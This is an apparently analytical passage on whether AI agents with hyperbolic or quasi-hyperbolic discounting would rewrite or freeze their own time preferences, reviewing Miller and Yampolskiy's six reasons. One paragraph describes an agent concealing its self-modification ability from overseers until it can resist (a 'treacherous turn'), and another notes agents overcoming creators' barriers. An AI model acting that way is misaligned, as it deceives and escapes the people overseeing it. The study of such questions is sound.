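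Tětek and colleagues do not cover hyperbolic agents, and their result for impatient agents would not carry over. In the running example, a sophisticated hyperbolic agent loses 2 by the day-0 weights if it cannot modify itself, and nothing if it can do so for free. Their argument about imperfect optimisers does extend to frozen hyperbolic weights, provided the total value is finite. A loss t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) as much today, so it can be at most ε(1 + t). With ε = 0.01, that is only 0.68 at step 67. The limit grows slowly because hyperbolic discounting slows at long delays, which makes the agent more careful about what it will become.

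### Reasons to leave the weights alone

Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why an artificial general intelligence might not fix its time inconsistency, or not at first. The simplest is that it may be unable to, perhaps because its creators have blocked changes to its utility function. This is the strongest reason for any system that does not control its own weights. Omohundro doubts that such barriers would hold against a powerful system, which might build another program to do what it cannot do itself. But in the running example, even a barrier the agent could overcome would be enough if overcoming it left the agent more than 2 units worse off.

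The agent might also not want to change. Its utility function could penalise modification directly, which has the same effect as a loss from making the change. Miller and Yampolskiy describe a person who most wants to marry someone very charitable but dislikes coming second to strangers. Removing the dislike might mean giving up something else the person values, so the person may prefer to live with the conflict. This analogy is less convincing for discounting, because the person's two desires conflict at a single moment, whereas the hyperbolic agent's day-0 weights already settle how it wants to trade one date against another. Freezing those weights gives up nothing the agent values on day 0.

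An agent might instead bind its later selves without rewriting its discounting. For a single choice, this may be easier than a rewrite, since a credible fine for taking the 16 would be enough. Miller and Yampolskiy also imagine an agent that reduces its future self's intelligence or information so that this self defers to the earlier, better-informed plan. They acknowledge that this fails if the future self will face too many situations to plan for, and that a less capable self may make poor decisions. Frozen weights cover every future choice at once and leave the agent's abilities intact, so the agent has less reason to avoid a rewrite as the number of choices grows.

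An agent might also delay rewriting its discounting. If it is under human control, it might hide its ability to modify itself until it is strong enough to resist, as in what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn". This assumes that the agent has a conflict with its overseers and that they would notice the change. Even then, waiting has a drawback that Miller and Yampolskiy do not mention. A sliding agent that waits until day 10 will freeze its day-10 weights, not the ones it has now, so its present self loses control over the change.

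The agent might also be too busy to rewrite its discounting. Miller and Yampolskiy describe a system that could permanently lose access to part of the universe's resources if it took a few nanoseconds to work on its preferences, because cosmic expansion is carrying those resources out of reach. The system could be justified in delaying the work if those nanoseconds were unusually valuable. Discounting alone would hardly justify a delay, since a hyperbolic discount curve measured in days is almost flat from one nanosecond to the next.

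The last reason comes from relativity. Frozen weights depend on elapsed time, and clocks run at different rates if they move at very different speeds or sit in different gravitational fields. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine an agent that sends a copy of itself to another solar system. Less time passes for the copy, so when it returns it prefers different trade-offs from the original. They also suggest that a future self might travel fast or approach a black hole to change how much time has passed for it.

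This is the weakest of the six for any agent that stays on Earth. Such an agent can avoid most of the difficulty by specifying one clock in its utility function. A more ordinary version of the problem occurs when someone resets a computer clock. If m returns to 0 on day 1, the agent again values the payments at 16 and 15 and takes the 16. A fully frozen agent still wants the 30 on day 1, so it would not reset the clock and would have a reason to protect it from others.

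### Putting off the change

An agent may know that it should rewrite its discounting but never do it. For example, the earlier quasi-hyperbolic agent with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 gives all future losses half the weight of immediate ones. It loses 3 units on the day it rewrites its discounting. For each day it delays, it loses 2 units the next day because of its preference reversals.

If the agent rewrites its discounting today, it loses 3 units. If it waits until tomorrow, it loses 2 units from the delay and 3 from the rewriting, which it values today as a loss of 0.5 × (2 + 3) = 2.5. It therefore waits if it expects to do the rewriting tomorrow. The next day it makes the same comparison and waits again. After 30 days it has lost 60 units to avoid losing 3. The agent foresees its reversals in other choices, since otherwise it would see no reason to rewrite, but it is naive about the rewriting itself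 and does not foresee that it will keep postponing it.

A sophisticated agent that keeps track of the date would avoid this problem. It waits today only if it expects to act tomorrow. If it expects to wait tomorrow and act the day after, the discounted total for waiting is 0.5 × (2 + 2 + 3) = 3.5, which is more than the 3 for acting now, so it acts today. In equilibrium it is willing to act every second day, so it delays by at most one day.

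Whether this problem arises depends on how much utility the agent loses by rewriting its discounting. If it loses c by rewriting now, it loses 0.5 × (2 + c) by waiting a day, which is less than c only if c is above 2. If c is below 2, even the agent that trusts its later self rewrites immediately.

### Trained agents

These arguments concern idealised agents, and none of the three programs described below could choose to change its own discounting. Miller and Yampolskiy wrote in 2019 that, as far as they knew, nobody had modelled agents that can modify their own inconsistent time preferences. They mention Fedus and colleagues' hyperbolic agent as related work, but it combines its heads with fixed weights and has no action that changes them. Samiei and colleagues' agent does change how it weights its discount factors, but only through its training rule, and it never evaluates the change as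 an option. Kurth-Nelson and Redish's program learned to remove a tempting choice, which left its discounting unchanged.

Miller and Yampolskiy expect the question to arise in practice. They argue that if an advanced system's utility function emerges unpredictably from its code, it will almost certainly be time inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. But we can't infer which discount functions training tends to produce from the fact that most possible ones are inconsistent, and a system trained with exponential discounting may not end up with one drawn at random from all of them.

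Researchers could test this without an advanced system. They could give Kurth-Nelson and Redish's program an extra action 100 steps before it chooses between the smaller and larger rewards. This action would start multiplying each learner's weight by its discount factor at every step, which would lead the program to take the larger reward when it reached the choice. If the program learned to use this action, just as it learned to remove the temptation, it would be changing its own discounting because of what the change brings. Researchers could also offer a switch to exponential discounting, and include choices that no single γ gets right, to see which change the program chooses.
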